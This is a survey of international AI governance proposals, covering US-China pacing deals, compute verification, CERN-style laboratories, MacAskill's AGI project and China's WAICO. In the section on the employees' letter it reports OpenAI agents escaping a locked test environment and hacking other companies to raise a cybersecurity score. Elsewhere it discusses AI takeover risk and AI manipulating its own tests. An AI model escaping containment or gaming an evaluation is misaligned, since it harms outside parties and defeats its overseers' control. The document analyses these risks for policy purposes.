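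The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily reach them. If either side broke the agreement, both would lose the computing power they had added since signing it, and nobody would have to bomb a city. The idea is ingenious, but each government would have to put the basis of its future economy within reach of its main adversary. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan covers the monitoring and destruction of compute in detail but includes almost nothing on how the parties would make decisions. If American regulators thought a model was safe and Chinese regulators did not, it is unclear who would prevail.

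MIRI and the AI Futures Project also disagree about how to handle research ideas. In the debate under the AI Futures Project's launch post, a commenter who favours a blanket ban on new models objected that publishing research would help someone find a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Kokotajlo's group wants to steer progress towards larger training runs and away from better algorithms, because governments cannot recall an algorithm the way they can switch off a data centre. That reduces the danger, but it is in tension with the group's rule that developers must publish their methods. The group also includes a halt like MIRI's as "Plan S" and said in the same debate that it might even be better than Plan A.

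Plan B is for a world in which China refuses an agreement. On 1 December 2026 Lifland recommended pausing AI research immediately, partly to show China that America was serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. America should resume research only if the Chinese government still seemed determined to race, and then "as slowly as possible without losing to China", while taking steps to slow China down. In AI 2040's longer version of the plan, the US government merges the leading American laboratories into one project under the president and sabotages Chinese laboratories. By 2031 the president must choose between handing power to AI and moving closer to war.

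Its authors dislike Plan B. According to Hamamoto, they warn that a government could easily adopt the sabotage without the slowdown. Lifland puts the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 72% under Plan A, 50% under Plan B and 25% in an all-out race, though he has little confidence in the exact figures. The authors' estimates of the chance of Plan A happening range from 3% to 15%. They consider the all-out race most likely, at 25% to 50%.

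Since publishing the scenario, Kokotajlo has come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He thinks Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so an American slowdown would also slow China. Anthropic's complaint about distillation implies a similar dependence. If the dependence is as strong as both suggest, slowing down would reduce the American lead less than supporters of a race usually assume.

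People who favour a pause disagree about whether to prepare for both outcomes. In *Against SURA* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander defends working for a global pause while keeping cautious companies in front, so that they can use their lead to work on safety if no pause comes. On this view, a person can want a treaty with China and still care who is ahead. He thinks too many newcomers want those companies to stop immediately, whatever their competitors do.

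### The employees' letter and the Institute for Progress

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, employees of the leading American AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed within a day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). By 2 August Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

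The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They are afraid that AI will soon speed up AI research, and that competition will stop any one company from holding back. But they do not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. A modest request is easier to sign, so the number of names says more about how worried employees are than about how many would accept MIRI's treaty or Plan A. It is still striking that Amodei signed, since only two months earlier his company had published an essay about extending the American lead. (In September he set out a pacing plan of his own, which ends with an agreement that includes China.)

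The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, assessed the letter and turned it into 23 recommendations. Its researchers found good evidence that AI is taking over more of AI research. They were less sure how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be, but thought the possible harm serious enough to prepare for. They propose "if-then" pacing. Officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too risky. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move staff and computing power into safety research or into spreading existing AI. Under this definition, AI could improve much faster than it does now and still count as paced.

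IFP combines ideas that other authors treat as alternatives. Seven of its recommendations would extend the American lead, for instance by closing gaps in chip controls, tightening controls on chipmaking equipment and stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models. Six would develop technology for verifying an agreement. Under two more, the United States would use its AI talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI's abilities and to prepare verification measures, and national AI institutes would work together on the same problems.

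IFP expects the lead to give America time and leverage, and the verification work to give it the option of a deal. Its plan is probably the easiest of these for a government unsure how worried to be, since most of the measures would be useful even if automated research turned out to be harmless. Its weakness is that Beijing will see the chip controls long before it sees any benefit from the guidelines.

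### What China might accept

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib take up that difficulty in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), published by Lawfare on 6 October. They argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. If both countries slowed by the same amount, the country in front would stay in front, so Chinese leaders would see a deal that Americans considered neutral as a promise never to catch up. Goldstein and Salib do not rule out a deal, but say the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" and use the threat to get a mutual agreement. Under the bargain described in the subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", the United States would give up the power to hold China back, and both countries would control their speed.

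Aschenbrenner would make his offer only once China could no longer win, whereas Goldstein and Salib want a bargain that China would have reason to accept while it still hopes to catch up. The threat behind such a bargain works only if Beijing believes that America can slow China down and that America will stop once there is a deal. Beijing may be harder to convince of the second point. Amodei has said he would refuse to sell China chips in any case, and Washington cannot bargain with a control it will never lift.

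The other plans differ considerably when judged by this argument. Scher and colleagues would openly give up the American lead, and Plan A would let companies in many countries, including China, reach the frontier, so both offer China something close to equality. IFP asks for tighter controls and for joint guidelines but does not specify which controls America would relax in return for an agreement.

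Some American conservatives are more confident. In May 2026, around the time of President Trump's meeting with Xi, Mark Beall argued for a deal in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. Beall had recently been to Beijing, where he remarked that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," his Chinese counterpart replied. This is only one remark, but it suggests that Chinese officials might see arms control with America as something weaker powers do before they collapse.

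On the other side of American politics, the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, urged both governments in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (September 2026) to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. Proposals for an agreement with China, like proposals for a lead over China, therefore come from supporters of both parties.

### Whether inspectors could catch a cheat

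The usual objection to all of these plans is that China would cheat without being detected. The strength of this objection depends on what the agreement limits. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, lists things that governments might want to check, from the amount of computing power to safety test results and the uses of a finished model. Computing power is the easiest of these to check, because it depends on expensive chips from a handful of factories, and large data centres need conspicuous buildings and power supplies.

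Kokotajlo says about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that owners could declare. He thinks the first verification devices would cost less than $10 billion in total and add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of a new data centre. *AI 2040* describes a possible search for hidden chips. By the end of the first year, investigators cannot trace about 1% of the chips sold. They find half of these with satellite images, and governments offer cash and an amnesty for the rest.

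By the scenario's figures, one per cent would equal about 2.8 million H100s. If a government could gather them all into one network and run them at half speed, they would reach MIRI's ban threshold in about 12 minutes. This is a worst case, since smuggled chips would in practice be scattered among many owners, but it illustrates why Scher and colleagues care about the absolute number of hidden chips rather than their share of the total.

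Hidden chips would also matter more under a halt than under Plan A. Kokotajlo argues that under Plan A a covert project could not keep pace with the open ones, which would have nearly all the chips and keep improving. MIRI's treaty would stop the open projects, so a secret one would only have to pass the level they had reached. MIRI's plan therefore needs stricter verification than Plan A. It also depends on banning research, which is much harder to police than data centres.

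The technology for verifying an agreement is promising but unfinished. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), found that governments could verify many agreements without speculative advances, and some of them with existing hardware. The researchers thought rules for data centres could be verifiable within a few years, given serious effort, but expected some other activities to remain difficult to verify. One scheme would put simple, single-purpose monitoring devices in data centres and have both sides build a shared facility, which could check the records without revealing commercial or military secrets. A year later, according to Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026), only "a small group of engineers" was building technology for a slowdown. IFP has asked for someone to build a fully verifiable data centre, which suggests that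 none exists.

An agreement signed tomorrow would therefore have to rely on declarations, satellites, spies and inspectors with physical access to the chips. These could probably expose a large new data centre, but would be much less likely to expose a clever algorithm or a secret training run inside a military site. Inspections are also politically difficult. In one branch of *AI 2040*, talks collapse because China insists on checking for itself and America will not let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. Devices that prove compliance without revealing secrets would make that dispute easier to settle, which is a good reason to develop them before anyone needs them. The location checks on chips that the White House has proposed to stop smuggling could also help.

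Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, sets a lower standard. She writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that perfect verification is impossible, so the aim should be to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice. She proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing more research by itself or attempting to manipulate its own tests, and on which work must slow or stop when they appear. Each country would have to concede less than under a permanent speed limit. But most of her warning signs would appear inside a company's own systems, which are harder for a foreign government to observe than a building full of chips.

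The objection is therefore strong against bans on research and against agreements that depend on what happens inside a laboratory. It is much weaker against limits on large data centres, if governments begin the engineering soon.

### Frames of the American slowdown plans

| Text | Main requests concerning other countries | Dominant frame | Second frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement (November 2025), Scher and colleagues | Ban large training runs everywhere, monitor chips, restrict research | Shared-problem | None |
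| Townhall column (May 2026), Beall | Use American leverage to get a deal with China | Lead-then-negotiate | None |
| *AI 2040* (July 2026), AI Futures Project | Slow down together under mutual inspection; slow China down if it refuses | Shared-problem | Race |
| Pacing the Frontier (July 2026), company employees | Support an international effort to build tools for pacing | Shared-problem | None |
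| Report on the employees' letter (2026), IFP | Tighten chip controls, develop verification, write guidelines with China | Lead-then-negotiate | Shared-problem |
| Report on pacing (September 2026), Center for American Progress | Define safety concerns with China and share research | Shared-problem | None |
| Fortune commentary (September 2026), Wagman | Agree on warning signs and brakes | Shared-problem | None |
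| Lawfare article (October 2026), Goldstein and Salib | Use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal | Lead-then-negotiate | Shared-problem |

IFP's report is the hardest to classify. Its recommendations on verification and cooperation slightly outnumber those on the American lead, which would favour the shared-problem frame. But several of the verification measures involve only the United States, including better ways for intelligence agencies to monitor foreign computing power, and IFP values the lead partly as leverage. The joint guidelines are a small agreement, but they distinguish IFP from Anthropic, which asks for most of the same controls without any agreement.

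On its own, Plan B would be a race plan, because success would mean staying ahead of China. The AI Futures Project wants it only if negotiations fail, so it counts as the second frame of a shared-problem plan. Lifland could therefore recommend some of the same chip controls as Amodei, but he would do so because China had refused a deal, whereas Amodei doubted that it would ever accept one.

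## European, British and Canadian plans for shared institutions

European, British and Canadian authors write more than American authors about institutions: who should build superintelligence or prevent it, who should inspect the builders, and how many votes each country should have. American authors can advise their government to outrun China, slow down or offer China a deal. That advice would be of little use to European, British or Canadian governments, because none of them controls enough of frontier AI to act on it.

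ControlAI, a London campaign group, makes the bluntest case for such institutions in its proposal for an agreement between middle powers, the influential countries that do not lead frontier AI. According to a summary that Eva B posted on the forum LessWrong, a middle power that allies itself with a superpower must hope that the superpower still respects its sovereignty after gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else. The ally also has little or no influence over whether the superpower keeps control of its AI, and if the superpower loses control, the ally's people die along with everyone else.

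The argument is good if AI gives its owner a decisive advantage. But if AI turns out to be just another important industry, a country can do reasonably well by buying it abroad, as most countries do with airliners. Some middle powers are also less helpless than the argument implies, since both superpowers want Dutch chipmaking machines.

### A European laboratory on the model of CERN

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a favourite model for these plans. Governments split the cost of equipment that none of them would buy alone, and their scientists all use it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed something similar for AI in July 2024. The most detailed design is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels.

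Their laboratory would study how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy, use the results to build large models, and develop applications and hardware. Programme directors would spend three months defending their plans before experts, then coordinate teams at universities and companies across Europe for five to seven years. In-house teams in secure buildings would do the work that others could misuse, such as research on cyberattacks. At least a quarter of the staff budget and computing power would go to basic research, because projects with quick results would otherwise crowd it out.

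At first the laboratory would publish its models for anyone to use. If they became too dangerous for that, it would license them to vetted companies, and at the highest level of risk it would keep them on its own computers and sell access. Political representatives of the member countries would set the strategy but leave daily decisions to the staff. The laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years.

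The founding members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could later become partial members, with access only to less sensitive work. The proposal accurately describes the laboratory as "an international institution that advances European goals". Pataki and Reddel, two of its five authors, called it the EU's best chance of having a say in global AI development. An earlier version appeared in the Centre for Future Generations' *How the "CERN for AI" idea could become Europe's path* (2024), where Reddel listed Europe's economic future, security and geopolitical standing ahead of trustworthy AI as reasons for the laboratory.

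The original CERN had similar motives, since its founders wanted to stop scientists from leaving post-war Europe for America. Owning a particle accelerator does not give a country power over its neighbours, but the AI laboratory is meant to eventually be able to advance the most powerful systems in the world, which would make it another competitor at the frontier. Its designers do not ask the United States or China to slow down. Its main contribution to everyone's safety would be methods that American and Chinese companies might copy.

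That could be valuable, though catching up would be hard. The budget is roughly €11 billion a year, while Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. The paper cites DeepSeek, which did well with relatively little money, as a reason for optimism.

Miles Brundage, an American who used to work at OpenAI, also supports a CERN for AI. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he says its purpose should be to design the technology safely, securely and in the global interest. His argument does not depend on Europe being behind.

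### Hassabis's inspectorate, and its American successor

Demis Hassabis was born in London and runs Google DeepMind from there, but the company has belonged to Google since 2014. In April 2025 he wanted a research hub like CERN for artificial general intelligence and an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025).

Countries report their nuclear material to the nuclear agency, whose inspectors visit the sites and compare the reports with what they find. The agency's board can refer a country that cheats to the UN Security Council. For AI, inspectors would presumably check data centres and training runs. Middle powers have reason to be wary of copying this model too closely, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons but lets the five nuclear powers it recognises choose which civilian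 sites to open. On the same terms, an AI agency would inspect Dutch and Canadian data centres, but only the American and Chinese sites that those governments chose to open.

In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), an interview at the Paris AI summit that February, Hassabis said that rules had to be international because nations would otherwise compete, but he had no specific plan for getting them to cooperate. He pointed to climate change as a discouraging precedent.

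By July 2026, Hassabis had a plan that would start in the United States. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates Wall Street under government supervision. Companies would give it their most capable models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the American market. The rules could apply to models from any country, and the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis hoped that other countries would then agree on common rules for the worst risks.

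This is a large change of method, though probably not of aim. As recently as January 2026, Hassabis told an interviewer at Davos that he had always dreamed of scientists finishing the last steps to AGI together in an international CERN for AI. The American plan has two practical advantages. Losing access to the American market would hurt companies at once, and Hassabis had someone to negotiate with. He said he was hearing positive things from the Trump administration and wanted the body running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). However, a Chinese company that sells nothing in America could ignore the plan.

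Hassabis's British nationality does little to explain the plan. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wanted the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach (Axios, *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, 2026). All three run companies that the US government can regulate. Hassabis also shares some of Amodei's worries about rival states. When Perrigo asked him about DeepMind's work for armed forces in a TIME interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), Hassabis replied that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted any more. Asked what kept him up at night, he named international standards and cooperation.

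### Bengio's network of laboratories

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal and one of the pioneers of modern AI, plans for the possibility that regulation will fail. His *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* describes the network as a plan B in case criminals get hold of dangerous AI, a few people use it to seize power, or it escapes human control.

In a recorded conversation, Heller and Bengio discussed non-profit laboratories, independent of governments, that would work together to defend democracy and human rights and to protect people from rogue AI. Part of their job would be to develop countermeasures against dangerous systems built by others. The laboratories would be in several countries so that no single failure could ruin the whole effort. If one government turned authoritarian and took over its local laboratory, or one laboratory lost control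 of a model, the others could respond.

In comments to an American government advisory committee, Bengio proposed a treaty alongside the network. Countries would pass similar laws and accept international monitoring, because computer and biological viruses cross borders. He said countries in the Global South should get some of the benefits of AI in return for signing.

The network would protect against abuse of power better than a single central laboratory, but it would give thieves more places to steal from. Defending against an advanced system may also require one nearly as advanced, in which case the laboratories would be building the kind of system they were trying to defend against. The laboratories would also need a great deal of computing power. Governments are the obvious source of money on that scale, and they tend to want a say in the laboratories they fund.

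### Intelsat for AGI

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford research group Forethought, uses Intelsat as its precedent. Countries founded Intelsat in the 1960s to own a global system of communications satellites. The report treats a commercial project as a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project because AGI would mostly have commercial uses. The American share of Intelsat began at about 61% and fell as more countries joined.

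William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher at Forethought, turned the precedent into a plan with a draft treaty in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the chip supply. Together they would pay one or more companies to build AGI and then superintelligence, and would ban frontier training outside the project.

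The United States would have 52% of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or whether to release it, would need the support of two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The United States could block any major decision, and so could any four of the other founders.

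MacAskill expects a coalition to be safer than one democracy because few democratic leaders want to be dictators. One country may elect a leader who does, but the typical leader in a group of nine is much less likely to want this. This is a good argument for a body in which the typical member decides, but in the body MacAskill proposes, a US president who wanted to be a dictator would still win every ordinary vote.

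The plan therefore relies on physical safeguards too. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leadership would have access to kill switches. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, so that nobody could use it without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. MacAskill proposes this arrangement only "if technically feasible". The kill switches would have to work even in the other half of the data centres, which American soldiers could surround.

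Countries outside the project that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap access to AI, a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all trade in AI. China could join later, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding members partly to make that easier.

The United States might prefer to build AGI alone. To dissuade it, allies could withhold chipmaking machines, close their markets or threaten to build a rival, an "Airbus for AGI". MacAskill thinks such threats are unlikely today but would become more plausible once governments saw superintelligence coming. He also thinks they need not be very credible, because the plan would require so little of the United States. The plan would even help the country "to entrench its dominance in AI".

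MacAskill admits that the project's membership is unjust to most of the world's people, and calls the note a work in progress. The project would also speed AI up at first, through training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He accepts this because a project well ahead of its rivals could stop for a few months when it mattered. Aschenbrenner and Amodei also argue for a lead on these grounds, and MacAskill adds a way for allies to hold the leader to such a pause.

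### ControlAI's two plans for stopping superintelligence

ControlAI's A Narrow Path, which Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport published in October 2024, proposes a three-phase plan. Governments would first prevent superintelligence for 20 years by licensing large-scale AI development and banning dangerous abilities, such as the ability to improve AI. They would then set up international institutions strong enough to prevent conflict over AI, including a joint research laboratory. Only after that would people develop more powerful AI that they could understand and control.

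Much of this resembles MIRI's draft agreement and has the same difficulty, which is that the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, have to want it. ControlAI's later proposal covers the case where they don't. Middle powers would form a coalition to deter any country, including those two, from developing superintelligence. They would restrict trade in chips and AI services with countries outside the agreement, and would increase the penalties as an outsider came closer to superintelligence, up to complete economic isolation. In an extreme case, members could treat the outsider's project as an imminent attack and claim a right to defend themselves. Eva B suggests borrowing six articles of MIRI's text for inspections.

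The coalition would have some leverage through the chip supply chain. But many of the likely members rely on American troops and weapons for their defence, and cutting off trade would hurt them at least as much as it hurt the United States. Their leaders would have to consider superintelligence more dangerous than a break with the United States. If they waited until that was obvious, they might be too late to deter anyone.

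### Technological sovereignty and Pax Silica

The European Commission's own plan is much more conventional and, like Canada's strategy, is mainly about how to gain from AI. Its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 promises a network of "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to supercomputers, and up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It also covers data, skills, business adoption and simpler rules.

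The Commission also announced a shared resource for science called RAISE. The Centre for Future Generations thought that RAISE, if governments designed it well, could become the research hub of a CERN for AI. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argued that the initiatives fell far short and that Europe needed a real pan-European centre to restore its technological sovereignty.

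Technological sovereignty means not depending on technology that foreigners control. The term can be used to justify almost any spending on European computers, but it took on a concrete meaning in June 2026, when the American government ordered Anthropic to switch off Fable, its most capable model, for every foreign national. Air Street Press's *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty*, from a London investment firm, argued that the real danger was that everyone outside the United States and China relied on AI suppliers who could cut them off, rather than rogue machines. Investors in European start-ups have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the order illustrated it well, even though Anthropic restored the model on 1 July.

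Less than two weeks after the order, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition. It aims to reduce dependence on China by securing supplies of AI technology, chips, raw materials and energy, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026). The EU had stayed out at first, while two of its members, Finland and Sweden, joined. Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined at the same time as the EU, and five more countries were due to join that week, bringing the total to 24.

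Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, quoted a Shanghai professor who warned that Europe might have to buy more American technology. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which would naturally like Europe to stay out of Pax Silica. But it also cited a Euronews report that France, which has no such motive, had called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe".

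The declaration is not legally binding, so the EU has not given up much yet. The EU's two policies are easier to reconcile than the French complaint implies. A gigafactory needs advanced chips, and Europe needs a secure supply as long as it cannot make its own. Joining the coalition may be the quickest way to build the sovereign data centres, but they would run on American chips.

Some Europeans see no realistic alternative to following Washington. Sebastian Mallaby, a British journalist who has written a book about Hassabis, makes this case in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026). According to The Wire China, he also wrote after a visit to China that American chip controls had failed and that the United States and China needed a safety agreement like those of the Cold War, so he is not arguing for a race. He is a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American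 think tank, and hardly counts as a European author if authors are classified by employer.

### Cooperation and the interests of countries that are behind

These authors often call their plans international or multilateral. In the full sense, a multilateral arrangement is one where several countries jointly make rules that bind them all. The European laboratory is multilateral among its members but makes no rules for anyone else. MacAskill's project has nine founders, one of which can outvote the rest on most matters. Hassabis's standards body would begin as an American institution and become multilateral only if other countries joined or copied it. Bengio's treaty and A Narrow Path fit this definition best. The middle-power coalition would also make its rules jointly, but it would try to impose them on countries that had never agreed to them. Neither the European laboratory nor MacAskill's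 project has China as a founder, and China has since founded its own body, WAICO.

A country with no advanced AI development to stop gives up little by accepting common rules. When an author from such a country recommends them, it is hard to tell whether the motive is a commitment to cooperation or a wish to hold back the countries in the lead. It helps to ask whether the argument would still work if the author's own country were ahead.

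Much of the argument for the European laboratory would not. It rests on Europe missing out, and if Europe were ahead, the same concern for its economy and security would be a reason to stay there. ControlAI's argument would survive, because a British superintelligence that escaped control would be as deadly as an American one. MIRI makes nearly the same case from California. Bengio's would survive too, since he wants several laboratories precisely because any government, including a friendly one, might abuse its power. Hassabis already runs one of the leading companies, so his willingness to let an outside body slow it down is better evidence of commitment than the same offer from someone with nothing to slow. (It is not perfect evidence, because the rule would slow his competitors as well.)

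Being behind in AI does not reliably make governments cooperative. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the communique on AI safety. A country that cannot win can try to restrain the leader or become its favoured partner, and the second is often easier. Britain and the EU are both in Pax Silica, and middle powers have formed no coalition against superintelligence.

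| Text and place of work | Main requests concerning other countries | Dominant frame | Second frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of laboratories, Bengio (Montreal) | Pool safety and defence research, sign a treaty, share benefits | Shared-problem | Access |
| A Narrow Path (October 2024), ControlAI (London) | Prevent superintelligence for 20 years, build common institutions | Shared-problem | None |
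| *Building CERN for AI* (2025), Petropoulos and colleagues (Brussels) | Pool money and talent among trusted countries | Access | Shared-problem |
| AI Continent Action Plan (April 2025), European Commission (Brussels) | Build and adopt AI at home to catch up | Access | Race |
| Middle-power agreement, ControlAI (London) | Deter superintelligence anywhere | Shared-problem | None |
| International AGI project (January 2026), MacAskill (Oxford) | Form a democratic monopoly, offer benefits to countries that stop | Lead-then-negotiate | Shared-problem |
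| Pax Silica declaration, joined June 2026, EU (Brussels) | Secure supply chains with the US, depend less on China | Race | None |
| Essay on sovereignty (June 2026), Air Street Press (London) | Stop relying on foreign AI | Access | None |
| Framework for frontier AI (July 2026), Hassabis (London) | Start with an American standards body, then agree on common standards | Shared-problem | None |
| Interview (September 2026), Mallaby (American think tank) | Follow the American lead, talk to China about safety | Shared-problem | None |

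MacAskill's plan counts as lead-then-negotiate because the project would first get far ahead of everyone else, then use that position to make other countries stop. It resembles a shared-problem plan in that its members would bind themselves from the start. The Commission's plan uses the instruments of a race, but Europe has no lead to defend and mainly fears dependence.

The access frame, which people usually associate with poor countries, also fits these texts from some of the richest, whose writers fear being customers of an industry that other countries own and govern. These countries differ from the Global South mostly in that they can afford to try building their own industry.

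## Chinese proposals for global AI governance

The Chinese government also frames AI governance mostly as a question of access, although only the United States is ahead of China in AI. It still calls China a developing country, which is increasingly hard to believe, but American export controls do prevent Chinese companies from buying the best chips. Its proposals cover both poor countries' lack of data centres and Chinese laboratories' lack of Nvidia chips.

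### The argument in Beijing's own terms

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". Economists define a public good as something, such as street lighting, that people can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can be prevented from using. The best American models don't fit this definition, since their owners charge for access and can withdraw it. Chinese officials seem to use the term more loosely, for something that ought to benefit every country. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run, come closest to the economists' definition, and Chinese companies publish the best of them.

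According to the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". The initiative opposes forming exclusive groups to hold other countries back. It also opposes disrupting the supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", Beijing's usual phrase for sanctions and export controls like those of the United States. It calls for governments to work out common rules through the United Nations, where developing countries are in the majority.

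Beijing and the American advocates of a lead disagree over the words "social system." For those advocates, the danger of permanent repression is a reason to treat China differently. Beijing rejects that reasoning on principle but does not answer it. Its texts contain no safeguard against a government using AI on its own citizens, and their emphasis on national sovereignty makes it hard for foreigners to ask for one.

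An equal right to develop AI does not settle which systems nobody should develop. The Non-Proliferation Treaty combines a right to peaceful nuclear energy with a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. A Chinese proposal could likewise combine open access to ordinary AI with a ban on systems that nobody can control, but so far Beijing has published only the open-access part.

### From the 2023 initiative to the 2025 action plan

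Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The United States had tightened its export controls on chips the day before. China's ambassador to the UN sent the initiative's text to the Secretary-General within a week.

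Much of the Initiative would be uncontroversial in the European Union or Canada. China asks for privacy laws, ethical review, protection against discrimination and restraint in military AI. It wants governments to test AI systems according to their level of risk, and developers to build systems that people can monitor and trace and that always remain under human control. It also supports discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI.

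In 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI and development by consensus (Basu 2026, *China's Pivot on Global AI*). No country, including the United States, forced a vote. China and Zambia now chair a group of supporters that runs seminars for officials from developing countries.

The Action Plan followed in July 2025, a few days after the White House published its own. It has 13 points, most of them about building and spreading AI: data centres, clean power, open-source software, shared data, and AI in farming, schools and hospitals. In the tenth point, on safety, China proposes risk assessments, a system for testing AI, and shared information about emergencies. Elsewhere in the plan, China asks leading countries to recognise one another's safety assessments. If the countries trusted each other's testers, this could spare developers from repeating the same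 test in every country.

Neither the Initiative nor the Action Plan mentions superintelligence or proposes a limit on how capable a model may become. They barely qualify as transition plans when judged by Parikh's three tasks, and only because they discuss human control and misuse.

### What WAICO can and cannot do

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the conference that published the Action Plan, and China and 28 other countries signed its founding agreement a year later, on 16 July 2026. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation on AI and its governance, and to keep the technology developing in "a beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries signed at the end of the month. By early November, a Chinese planning official put the number of founding members at 38 and said that China was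 still working to get the organisation running, according to CRI's *China fördert konkreten Betrieb von Weltorganisation für KI-Zusammenarbeit* (2026).

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37 countries in WAICO. Sixteen are in Asia, counting Russia, thirteen are in Africa, and five are in Latin America and the Caribbean. The other three, Belarus, Serbia and Georgia, are in Europe. The list includes no major Western democracy. India and Thailand are also absent, although Thailand's prime minister praised the new body in a speech at the Shanghai conference.

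Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, reviews the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO is meant to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, train people, and help members align their strategies, rules and technical standards. It should also encourage open-source development and contribute to the UN's work. Any state can apply to join. Members' annual contributions will fund WAICO, but it may also accept donations from companies and individuals if its Council, the decision-making body, approves them.

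The agreement restricts WAICO to civilian AI, so the military advantage that worries the American authors is outside its remit. None of the functions that Magliveras lists would let WAICO inspect a laboratory, cap a training run or punish a member. China is the only member whose companies are near the frontier, and even if every member complied fully with the agreement, those companies could still train any model they chose. Magliveras thinks WAICO could one day adopt binding rules, and that the UN would find them hard to ignore because its own talks on AI cannot produce any.

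On paper, China has no special power over decisions. The Council is supposed to decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of all members. If all 38 founders ratified, a meeting would need 26 of them, and 18 votes could carry a decision. This is much more equal than MacAskill's AGI project, which has an American majority. In practice, China does not need a veto to get its way, because it proposed the organisation, hosts it and makes most of the technology it will distribute.

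China's legislature voted on 6 November to ratify the WAICO agreement, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* reported that China was the first founder to do so. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. Magliveras sees a risk in this low threshold, because WAICO could start work with only three members and stay small.

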